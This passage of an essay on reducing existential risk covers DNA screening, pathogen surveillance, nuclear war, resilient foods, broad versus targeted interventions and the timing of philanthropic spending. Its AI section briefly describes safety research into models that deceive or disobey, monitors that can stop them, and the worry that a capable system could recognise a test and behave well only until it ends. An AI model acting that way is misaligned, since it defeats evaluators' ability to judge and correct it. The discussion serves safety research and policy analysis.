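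Compulsory screening could be worth the cost even without a pandemic that threatens extinction. IFP cites British research estimating that it would return £3.50 for each £1 spent in the United Kingdom, counting only avoided economic damage and avoided loss of life and health. Such an estimate must rest on an assumed chance of an attack, for which there is little data. IFP knows of no case where anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

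IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who do this work full-time, and none who work full-time on securing the machines that make DNA in laboratories. Writing for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that runs a DNA security programme, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in biotechnology and AI since the spring have already made current screening methods insufficient on their own. They are optimistic about improving these methods, but are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it stops working. Sentinel Bio has also started a programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as automated laboratories and companies that do research under contract. This willingness to change course is a point in its favour, because a theory of change is useful only if the people using it revise it when one of its steps fails.

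If prevention fails, an early response matters a great deal, because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a warning four weeks earlier comes when there are 1/128 as many. But most diagnostic tests detect only a particular pathogen, so they will miss a new one. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* describes metagenomics, in which scientists read all the genetic material in a sample, from a patient's blood or a sewage works, to see which organisms are there. So far health services have used it only on a small scale.

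Britain is now trying the idea nationwide. In September 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced that it would extend its wastewater monitoring to selected hospitals and busy places such as transport hubs, at a cost of £3 million over two years. The system, PRISM, tests one sample for many purposes and could in principle detect a virus that nobody has seen before. In early trials it tracked norovirus, the common winter vomiting bug, and distinguished its strains. These results are encouraging, but recognising a familiar virus that infects huge numbers of people is much easier than noticing a few cases of an unknown one. Even a perfect detector only gives a warning, and the step most likely to fail is the next one, when officials have to decide whether an unusual signal in sewage justifies measures such as closing an airport.

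*The four pillars*, an essay on defending against engineered pathogens, lists early detection alongside three other measures: protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation in buildings, and rapidly developed medicines and vaccines. An attacker can design a pathogen to defeat a particular vaccine or antibiotic, as Soviet scientists tried to do when they engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. Designing one that passes through a good filter is harder. A reusable respirator with a rubber-like facepiece can last about twenty years in storage, and a well-fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure roughly a hundredfold. The aim is to keep power stations, farms and hospitals running while scientists develop a vaccine.

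The organisation ProEquip is working towards such a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. Buying respirators is fairly simple, but it is much harder to get them to the right people within days and have those people wear them properly for months. Nobody can rehearse this at full scale.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and for responding to them, and offered separate funding for people who want to move into biosecurity. One reason is the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Well-meaning scientists might create them, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Prevention could be unusually cheap in this case, because nobody has made such a bacterium and researchers could agree not to.

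### Nuclear war

A nuclear war could begin by mistake or because leaders chose to fight, and each calls for different kinds of prevention. To prevent a mistaken launch, states can improve their warning systems, require several people to approve an attack and give leaders a way to talk to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Running a hotline is a job for governments, but foundations can pay for research on how crises escalate and for unofficial meetings between former officials and officers.

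Those meetings lower the risk if they lead to better procedures, and if a leader who hears an alarm then calls the other side and believes the answer. That last step is probably the least reliable, since a government that had launched an attack would also deny it. A hotline between capitals also helps only when orders can reach the forces involved, so it would have been no use aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962.

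Arms control can lower the risk at more than one stage. Limits on weapons may make war less likely by reducing each side's fear of a surprise attack. If war comes anyway, fewer warheads would probably mean fewer burning cities and less smoke. Some strategists object that very small arsenals could be less stable, because an attacker might hope to destroy one in a single strike. Private funders' efforts usually fail at the step where two hostile governments have to agree. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

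Once a nuclear war has started, there is little time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a few decisions can cause enormous damage, so blocking even one would help greatly, but there are few chances to do so. After that, survival depends mainly on food, because a nuclear winter could stop harvests for years and ordinary stocks would last only months.

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little sunlight or in a colder climate. Candidates include seaweed, hardy crops moved closer to the equator, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A grant might pay first for research into which of these would work, then for a pilot plant, and then for a plan that a government could follow. The plan would help only if enough factories, fuel, seed and shipping survived the war. The step most likely to fail is the move from laboratory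 to mass production, which would have to happen within months and during a catastrophe.

*No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of which places could best withstand various global catastrophes, found that none is resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries. Countries are helped by growing enough food for themselves, being far from other countries, having good government, and having systems with no single point of failure. Some of these advantages conflict. For example, isolation helps a country keep out a disease but can leave it short of fuel or spare parts after a war.

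A refuge is a more extreme form of the same preparation, though it would do nothing for the billions of people outside it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a disagreement between Karim Jebari, who proposed underground refuges with a permanent staff and their own supplies, and Nick Beckstead, who argued that these would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity a chance of surviving something that kills nearly everyone else. Beckstead's argument seems stronger for a fast pandemic than for a nuclear winter, because a submarine carries only months of food, and its crew would then have to come ashore and grow more.

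### Advanced AI

Refuges offer much less protection against AI that is hostile to people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate plans for survival and act against them. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have thought something similar. Dividing their median forecast of extinction from each hazard by their median forecast of a catastrophe gives a crude estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 1% for engineered pathogens, 2% for nuclear war and 18% for AI. The large gap suggests that most of the protection against AI has to come from prevention, or from noticing early that a system is behaving dangerously and shutting it down.

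Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Some study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Others test whether it will deceive people or disobey them, or build monitors that watch its actions and can stop it.

If research halved the 40% probability that Carlsmith assigns to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones, and changed nothing else, his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would fall from 5% to 2.5%. But a company racing its competitors may not adopt a safety method that makes its product slower or less capable. A method that makes AI more reliable can also speed up AI development.

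Funders are trying to enlarge this field quickly. A September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes Project Tailwind, through which Coefficient Giving offers money to people who will found new AI safety organisations. It also describes the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to between 30 and 100 by September 2027. Hiring them is easier than finding useful problems for them to work on, because proofs need precise definitions and there is no agreed mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The institute's success may depend on whether its members can find problems that are both tractable and relevant to real systems.

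Rules could make developers use safety methods they would otherwise skip. A law might require tests before release, reports of accidents and inspections by outsiders. The chain resembles the one for DNA screening, but compliance is harder to test. An inspector can send a DNA supplier a test order and see whether the company catches it. No comparable test shows whether an AI system would misuse power it does not yet have, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A developer could therefore follow every rule and still release a dangerous system.

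Slowing AI development would give researchers and regulators more time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with the aim. Employees at several companies have since begun organising to hold their bosses to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, has promised a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up.

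A slowdown reduces the risk only if companies agree on what to slow, check that the others comply, and use the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose that dangerous systems are six years away and the safety research will take ten. Halving the pace would give researchers twelve years, which is enough. But if a company two years behind the leaders stayed out of the agreement and kept to the old pace, it would build dangerous systems in eight years, two years before the research was finished.

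## Is it better to work on known risks or on humanity's general capacity to cope?

DNA screening, respirator stockpiles and AI monitoring each guard against a known danger. A donor could instead fund better schools, more competent government or peace between the great powers, hoping that a wiser world would handle whatever dangers arise. In a dissertation on shaping the far future, Beckstead (2013) calls the first kind of work "targeted" and the second "broad". Stopping an asteroid is targeted, improving education for talented young people is broad, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between. Broad work relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail.

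Broad work often involves long chains of cause and effect, but the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the length of a chain from the number of separate chains. Promoting peace can lower existential risk through many chains, each with many steps. A bed net saves lives through one chain with few steps, while lobbying for a single law on DNA orders involves one chain with many steps. Even if each chain has only a one-in-three chance of working, ten independent chains give a 98% chance that at least one works. Chains are rarely independent, though, and ten that all depend on the same government may all fail if that government does.

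### The case for targeted work

By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about 60% of existential risk and engineered pandemics for about 20%. An improvement in humanity's general capacity to cope that did nothing about AI could therefore affect at most about 40% of the total.

Targeted work is also easier to check. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and inspectors can test DNA suppliers, but nobody can test whether a better school system has made extinction less likely.

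Ord also argues, according to the EA Forum entry, that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work. With logarithmic returns, this gap is very hard to overcome. If doubling the money for targeted work would remove just 0.01% of existential risk, and broad work has 10,000 times the budget, then doubling the broad budget would have to remove all existential risk for an extra dollar to do as much good there.

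That calculation treats broad work as one enormous field, but funding within it is very uneven. Most of the money goes to things like ordinary schooling, and very little goes to areas such as long-range forecasting, which Greaves and Tarsney (2023) consider quite neglected in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. The funding gap is a strong argument against giving to education in general, but a weak one against a small project that helps with many risks.

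### The case for broad work

Several writers defend broad work by imagining altruists of the past. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to have good ones. Sketching designs would be useless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against persecution might help. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost no modern science and would choose the wrong specific cause, but might correctly guess that peace and wisdom would matter. Gwern Branwen describes an Englishman in 1500 who tries to prevent the end of the world by studying the Devil, when he could have contributed to the economic growth that eventually paid for vaccines and rockets.

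Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. People today can therefore work on dangers that nobody in 1500 could have addressed. The examples have other weaknesses. Growth also paid for nuclear weapons, so the Englishman would have helped create the danger as well as the defences. Timing also matters more for safeguards, which must arrive before the catastrophe, than for a telephone, which is still useful if it arrives fifty years late.

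The case for broad work is stronger for dangers that nobody has identified. In his book, Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen man-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe this century, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics. Any such figure is a guess, but if this one is even roughly right, targeted work cannot address a large part of the risk. Stored food and competent officials would help in many disasters that nobody has planned for.

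The ranking of the known risks may also be wrong. The table compares a programme that cuts the risk from engineered pathogens by 10% with one that cuts every risk by 1%, first using Ord's estimates and then using the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk. The results are in percentage points of risk removed.

| Programme | Ord's estimates | Superforecasters' estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
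| Cuts engineered pathogen risk by 10% | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Cuts every risk by 1% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The broad programme is ten times better than the targeted one if the superforecasters are right, and half as good if Ord is right. Someone who gives the two sources equal weight should still choose the targeted programme, because it does so much good if the danger is large. Being unsure of the ranking makes the result of targeted work less predictable, but doesn't by itself make broad work better in expectation.

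Judging actions by their ripple effects can also lead to conclusions many people would find repugnant. Beckstead finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal, than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how much ordinary good works affect the distant future, or even how positive those effects are, which seems a good reason not to rank lives by their ripple effects.

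### Risk factors

Peace between great powers is the broad cause that people have come closest to measuring. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. Ord took the idea partly from public health, where researchers count the deaths from each disease and also ask how many would be prevented if nobody smoked.

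Let *R*₁ be the total existential risk this century if the great powers go to war with each other, *R*₀ the total if they do not, and *q* the chance that they do. The difference *R*₁ − *R*₀ is how much more dangerous a war makes the century. The total risk as things stand is

*R* = *qR*₁ + (1 − *q*)*R*₀,

so ruling out war would lower it by *R* − *R*₀ = *q*(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

Ord guesses that total existential risk would fall by about a tenth, from 16.7% to 15%, if people knew that the great powers would stay at peace. That reduction of 1.7 percentage points is larger than his estimates for nuclear war, climate change and all natural hazards combined.

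We also need a value for *q* to calculate *R*₁. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a forum post, quotes Stephen Clare's estimates of about a 45% chance of direct conflict between great powers this century and a 10% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War. Combining the 45% with Ord's guess gives a total risk of 18.7% if there is a war, 3.7 percentage points more than if there is not. Lowering the chance of war from 45% to 40% would then reduce total risk by about 0.19 percentage points, or 19 basis points. That reduction is worth $100 million at NunoSempere's strictest price per basis point and about $56 billion at his loosest.

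A security factor works the same way in reverse. If total risk is 16.7% with an agreement between the great powers and would be 17.5% without it, the agreement lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points.

These figures are easy to misuse. If a war led one side to rush out an unsafe AI system that killed everyone, the catastrophe would count under both war and AI, so the size of a risk factor cannot be added to the risks from individual hazards. One can also make a factor as large as one likes by defining it broadly. "People do not take existential risk seriously enough" might account for most of the danger, but a donor would still not know whether anyone can change it.

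Ord's question, which asks what we would believe if we *knew* there would be no war, has a subtler problem. That knowledge would also be evidence that governments were cooperating well, which lowers other risks. Preventing a war by luck, or by one narrow agreement, might achieve much less. Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change in a later update to his estimates. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, while evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

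Even if war is a large risk factor, money may do little to reduce it. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* notes that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on war, and that reducing its likelihood seems very difficult. It presents a fairly targeted approach to this broad cause as more promising: training people who understand both international conflict and another major risk, such as AI.

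### How many ways are there to help the far future?

Greaves and Tarsney ask whether the usual argument for longtermism supports broad work. They assume the argument succeeds, but point out that nearly all its examples concern reducing a few risks from technology. The argument therefore supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to those risks. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that the far future matters most in nearly every decision, and that this would stay true even if more than half of the world's output went towards improving the far future.

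Distant effects are usually too hard to predict, but extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney ask whether each of several other candidates would do more expected good than the best ways to help people in the next hundred years, such as providing bed nets.

| Candidate | How it might help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better education, foresight and health systems, and less war | Lowers existential risk indirectly | Highly plausible for at least some of these, though many are crowded |
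| Investing money for later donors | Gives future altruists more to spend | Very plausible that somewhat more of this would help |
| Faster economic growth | Makes later generations richer sooner | Unconvincing |
| Settling space | Raises the limit on resources and population | Promising |
| Permanently better values or political institutions | Tips civilisation into a better lasting state | Very uncertain |

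The verdict on growth rests on the assumption that wellbeing on Earth will eventually level off, in which case faster growth would bring that point forward without raising the level. Delay in settling space, however, would have a permanent effect, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move out of reach each year. People have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and there is no clear reason to expect an improvement to last.

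Among the indirect measures, Greaves and Tarsney are convinced by the case for bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum international standard. However, strengthening health systems did slightly worse than bed nets under Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population.

### Bodies that represent future generations

Some governments have tried to build concern for later generations into their institutions. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* explains why they might need to. Officials may not know or care about a policy's long-term effects. Even those who know and care face elections every few years, and voters reward quick results. Giving future people a representative would add some pressure to consider the long term.

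The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed four reforms: government research institutes that study long-term trends, citizens' assemblies that deliberate on behalf of future people, official statements of how a bill would affect future generations, and, most radically, a legislative chamber that represents those generations. All four would rely on living people to represent future people, who could never remove them for doing the job badly.

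Nobody has tried the chamber, but several countries have set up weaker bodies.

| Body | What it could do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, created in 2001 | Demand information from the government and comment on bills, which could delay them | Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post |
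| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, created in 2007 | Investigate complaints, mainly about the environment, and challenge official decisions | In 2012 it became a deputy's post within a general human rights office, with weaker powers |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, created in 1993 | Respond to a government report on the future in each parliamentary term | Became permanent in 2000 |
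| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, created by an Act of 2015 | Advise public bodies, review their work and make recommendations, with no veto | Still exists |

In Israel, critics complained that the commission cost too much and interfered with parliament's work. Finland's committee is made up of members of parliament, who are less likely to see it as a rival. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a body able to obstruct the government is more likely to make enemies who can abolish it than a purely advisory one, which is easier to ignore.

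Founders Pledge is more hopeful about how long institutions can last, citing Iceland's parliament, founded in 930, and Al-Azhar University in Cairo, founded in 970. But these examples are famous because they survived. A fair test would also include institutions that did not, such as Israel's commission, whose only commissioner served for about five years.

The Welsh Act is the most ambitious of these experiments. It requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven goals, including health, equality and a thriving Welsh language, and to consider the long term in their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. Supporters cite this as a success for the Act, but the first minister's reasons included the road's cost, so he might have cancelled it anyway. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies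 supported the Act's principles and were changing how they worked, but needed to apply them better.

That evidence shows how officials plan but doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Wales has no control over nuclear weapons, and none of the seven goals deals specifically with extinction. Founders Pledge lists the creation of future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom among recent successes, but creating a body is only the first step in its theory of change. It also says it is unsure how much short-term politics harms the long-term future, or how much reform would change policy. Given this record, a donor has little reason to prefer a general commissioner for the future to an official whose job is to prevent pandemics.

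### When each makes the other more useful

A targeted measure, such as the American policy on DNA orders, often needs a competent institution to carry it out. Suppose a safety method would remove 10% of the risk from AI if every developer used it, but only a fifth of the industry does, so it removes 2%. Doubling either the method's effectiveness or the share of developers who use it would raise that to 4%. Doubling both would raise it to 8%, so each improvement is worth more when someone else is making the other.

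When both kinds of work protect against the same failure, progress on one makes the other less valuable. If astronomers could reliably deflect every large asteroid, a refuge would no longer be worth building to survive an impact, though it might still help in a pandemic.

The balance also depends on how much money already goes to targeted work. Greaves and Tarsney give an example in which society divides its income between reducing existential risk and present consumption, with logarithmic returns to both, and currently spends about $1 billion a year on reducing risk. If an extra dollar for risk reduction does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone living on $500 a year, the ideal risk budget is slightly under 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal is about 71%. They think both ratios have serious defenders.

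Seventy-one per cent could mean a grim society in which most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have hardly any healthcare or entertainment. Greaves and Tarsney consider this possibility, but think it more plausible that the best targeted projects would run out early. After that, the most effective ways to reduce risk would be good government, a sound economy and an educated, contented population, which people already want for themselves. They also doubt that the grim society could last, because people would burn out or rebel.

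Many people cannot choose between the two kinds of work. A philanthropist can move money from schools to AI safety, but a transport minister cannot legally do the same with the bus budget.

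## Should money and effort be spent now or later?

A foundation that wants to reduce existential risk can spend its money this year or invest it and spend it later. A student can join a biosecurity project now or train for a few more years first. Waiting usually brings more money or skill and a better idea of how to use it, but a catastrophe may happen in the meantime.

### Ord's five considerations

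*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) describes five factors that affect when such work does the most good.

| Consideration | Why timing matters | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant dangers poorly and may work on the wrong one | Later work |
| Course setting | Correcting a wrong direction saves more effort if it happens early | Earlier work |
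| Self-improvement | A degree or a better-run organisation pays off for as long as it lasts | Earlier work |
| Growth | Recruits find further recruits, and investments compound | Earlier work |
| Serial depth | Some research has to proceed in stages, each building on the last | Earlier work |

The difficulty of predicting which work will be useful is mainly a problem for research on specific risks. Someone who spent ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might later find that another danger was larger, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Money and political influence keep their value better because people can redirect them as they learn more.

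Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, although growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. He is least sure about serial depth, since examples from business suggest that projects whose steps must be done in order need a head start of only a couple of years.

He concluded that the following decade should favour preparation, meaning work on direction, skills and growth, with more of the research on specific risks left for later decades. He thought it quite plausible that such research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

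This advice depended on when human-level AI was expected to arrive. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. Ord therefore put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away.

That decade ended in 2024, and the same reasoning now supports different choices depending on when someone expects dangerous AI to arrive. Suppose a researcher spends a year recruiting, and two people start useful work three years from now as a result. Together they will do 44 years of work if dangerous AI is 25 years away, and four years if it is five years away, which is still more than the year of research the recruiter gave up. Recruiting breaks even if dangerous AI is three and a half years away, or five years away if the year of recruiting yields only half a recruit on average.

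The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected AGI around 2050 if it arrives this century, which would leave time for such investments. AGI by 2030 would leave almost none. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than it was in 2014, when researchers had to guess what today's AI systems would be like, because they can now test safety methods on systems that people use.

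Ord's argument fits transition risks better than state risks such as nuclear war, where every year of preparation is also a year of danger.

### Risks that may arrive early

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that not knowing when a risk will arrive is a reason to do some specific research early. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in five years, while many more people will have a chance to work on one that arrives in fifty. If returns diminish, an extra year of work achieves more against the earlier danger, because less other work will be done on it.

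He compared AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 ("soon") with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). With logarithmic returns, the chance that an extra unit of work solves the problem is inversely proportional to all the work done on it before the deadline. The direct value of work on the "soon" problem, relative to work on the "later" one, is then

*P* × *N* × *R*.

Here *P* is how likely early arrival is relative to late arrival, *N* is how well-aimed today's work would be in the early case relative to the late one, and *R* is how many times as much work the later problem will receive in total as the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these three quantities and *H*, which is how many times as much work the later problem had already received.

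| Quantity | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *P* (relative likelihood) | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| *N* (relative aim) | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| *R* (relative total work) | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| *H* (relative past work) | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

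That formula assumes that today's work attracts no further work. If the field grows exponentially from the work already done, the ratio becomes *P* × *H*, or 0.66, and work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two and leaned slightly towards more work on early arrival. The inputs are so uncertain that combining the most extreme estimates in the first formula gives anything from 0.12 to 153.

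He also suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely early dates because they expect to look foolish. Preparing for a one-in-a-hundred danger may be sensible, but in 99 cases out of 100 it will look like a waste of time afterwards.

His "soon" period ends in 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before then as in the following fifty years would set *P* at 1. With the other medians unchanged, the formulas give 15 and 3, so both favour preparing for early arrival. The other medians have probably changed too, since many more people now work on AI safety and some of them already assume AI will come soon.

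Forethought is more cautious about this conclusion. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if AI arrives later, people can build up more resources and understanding before the critical period. Society would also have longer to deal with the other problems AI brings, so the future would be more worth saving. However, authoritarian countries would probably control more of that future. Forethought thinks efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away.

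### Saving for later

Patient philanthropy means investing money now to give a larger sum later. At 5% real growth, $1 million becomes $11.5 million in 50 years. But a fund can lose everything, for example through war, fraud or trustees who abandon its purpose. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the fund has a 64% chance of losing everything within 50 years, and the expected sum falls to about $4.2 million.

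The fund also has to grow faster than the price of what it will buy. If the cost of reducing risk rises by 3% a year, perhaps because it keeps pace with the world economy, that $4.2 million will buy only about as much as $950,000 buys today.

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) describes how Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest over 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million, more than twice Philadelphia's $2.3 million. Both funds are famous partly because they survived.

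Founders Pledge models a donor who cares about the long term and can either give away $1 million now or invest it in a stock-market index for ten years. The model multiplies three factors: the financial return, how much of the money still goes to good uses, and how much better or worse the best opportunities have become. It estimates a 70% chance that investing does more good. On average, investing does nine times as much good as giving now, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times.

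Stock-market returns explain only a small part of that average, since money in an index has typically doubled in a decade before adjusting for inflation. Most of the rest comes from learning. Many of the experts surveyed by Founders Pledge saw a meaningful chance that research would find opportunities more than ten times as good, though Founders Pledge acknowledges important limitations in the survey and its sample. Donors also cannot all wait for this research, because some of them have to fund it.

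The case for keeping some money in reserve is stronger. A donor needs savings to respond to a rare opportunity. Founders Pledge notes that a fund of limited size would capture most of this benefit, and that its advice applies less well to budgets above $100 million. In 2021 it started a fund on this principle, with $1 million according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Founders Pledge still offers the fund to donors as "Humanity's emergency fund".

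Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a different reason to wait. He models funders who all pay for the same public good but differ in how much they prefer benefits now to benefits later. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. For example, a government that cares mainly about the next ten years may pay for those years whether or not a foundation helps. The foundation's early money would then mostly replace the government's, so the foundation does better to invest its money and spend it on the years the government neglects. This argument is weak wherever the present is already underfunded, because a grant to, say, a biosecurity project that nobody else would pay for this year doesn't replace anyone's money.

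### Is this an unusually influential time?

Saving is more attractive if money will do more good later. A commenter on the forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* credits Trammell with the view that the present is probably not the most important time in history, and that people should save for the time that is.

The simplest version of this argument relies on a base rate. If humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries and we know nothing else about them, the chance that this century is the most influential is only about one in 10,000. We would need strong evidence to overcome such low odds, and people in many earlier periods also thought their own time was decisive.

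Humanity has only recently acquired the means to destroy itself, and if this is a time of perils, the best chances to protect the future fall within a few generations. Anyone who doubts that the danger will pass, as Thorstad does, has less reason to think this century is special. Ord wrote in 2014 that the 22nd century quite plausibly held more existential risk than the 21st.

Giving now can be better than saving even if this century is far from the most influential. On the figures above, $1 saved for 50 years becomes $4.20 in expectation, so giving now is better if a dollar given then will do less than about 24% as much good as one given today. A fund also has to last until the influential time comes. With a 2% yearly risk of loss, it has a 13% chance of lasting a century and about a one-in-24,000 chance of lasting 500 years. The base-rate argument therefore seems a poor reason to save money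 for a distant century, though the influential time might be only a decade or two away.

The same commenter thinks that if donors had listened to Trammell, they might have put aside much of the money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder was a major donor. Saving would have helped only if donors had first moved the money into assets that did not depend on FTX, so the episode supports diversification at least as much as patience.

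### How fast to spend on AI safety

Many people who plan to give to AI safety hold their wealth as shares in AI companies, so for them waiting to give usually means keeping the shares.

*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people who hold equity in frontier AI companies should sell it and donate most of the money now. The post argues that far more money is likely to become available within one to two years, after which an extra dollar will achieve less. It adds that good projects lack funding today and that organisations funded early have time to grow.

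Rising share prices weaken this argument less than they might seem to. Suppose AI shares rise tenfold, so that every donor who kept them has ten times as much money. If total spending also rises tenfold and returns are logarithmic, each dollar does a tenth as much good, which cancels each donor's gain.

The main reply in the comments is that donors will know more in a year. One commenter uses invented numbers to illustrate this. He values $1 for his favourite project today as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. But he may have found a better project by then, so he would be just as happy with $1.40 in a year that he could spend on anything. He would therefore do better to wait if he expects his investments to grow by more than 40% in the year. If he expected to learn nothing, they would have to grow by more than 70%. Another commenter answers that much of what people learn comes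 from spending money and seeing what happens. That seems right for new kinds of project, which nobody can evaluate until someone tries them.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model to calculate the best rate of spending. In this model, the best rate is 5% of the money each year if the median date for AGI is a decade away. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even at 5% a year, about 60% of the original sum would remain after ten years, before counting investment returns. According to the post on AI shares, actual spending is a few per cent of donors' wealth, close to the model's rate for short timelines.

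Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a fuller model and concludes that donors should probably be spending more now. The model allows for diminishing returns and for a "fire alarm" that reveals AGI's arrival date shortly beforehand, so that the donor can spend everything left. An alarm makes saving more attractive only if organisations can use a large, sudden increase in funding.

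A fall in AI companies' value could also greatly reduce the funds. If a donor holds 80% of a fund in AI shares and those shares fall by 75%, the fund loses 60% of its value. Organisations that had counted on the money when hiring might have to dismiss staff.

One argument for holding the shares anyway is that they would probably be worth most if AI advanced quickly, when safety work would be most urgent. A crash might mean that progress had slowed and the field had more time. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice, so the money might come too late. Shares in listed AI companies are easier to sell but could fall in the same crash.

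### Limits on absorbing money, and buying AI labour

Donors who want to spend faster need people to choose and supervise the grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people do this for AI safety worldwide. They direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would oversee an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because there are so few grantmakers.

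A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* disputes this and names five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Both claims can be true, because those grants would total $50 million, which is a lot for the organisations but only 5% of $1 billion. Existing groups can probably use some more money quickly, but spending several times as much would require new organisations and people able to run them.

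One proposal for avoiding much of this limit is for donors to save money until AI systems can do safety research themselves, then pay for the computing power to run them. Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), with William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discussed spending philanthropic money this way during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI speeds up its own development.

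Donors who save money to buy AI labour later are betting that they can buy useful labour before the danger arrives. If an AI system could do a researcher's annual work for $3,000 instead of $300,000, the same money would buy a hundred times as much research. But AI companies would want the same computing power for their own work, and might bid up the price or refuse to sell. The research would be least trustworthy if the systems doing it were unsafe, and people would have little time to check it.

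Timing would also matter within such a period. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a single regulated AI company should divide its computing power over the 18 months in which AI advances from an automated programmer to a system better than the top experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI under that allocation. He takes this figure from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not offer it as an estimate.

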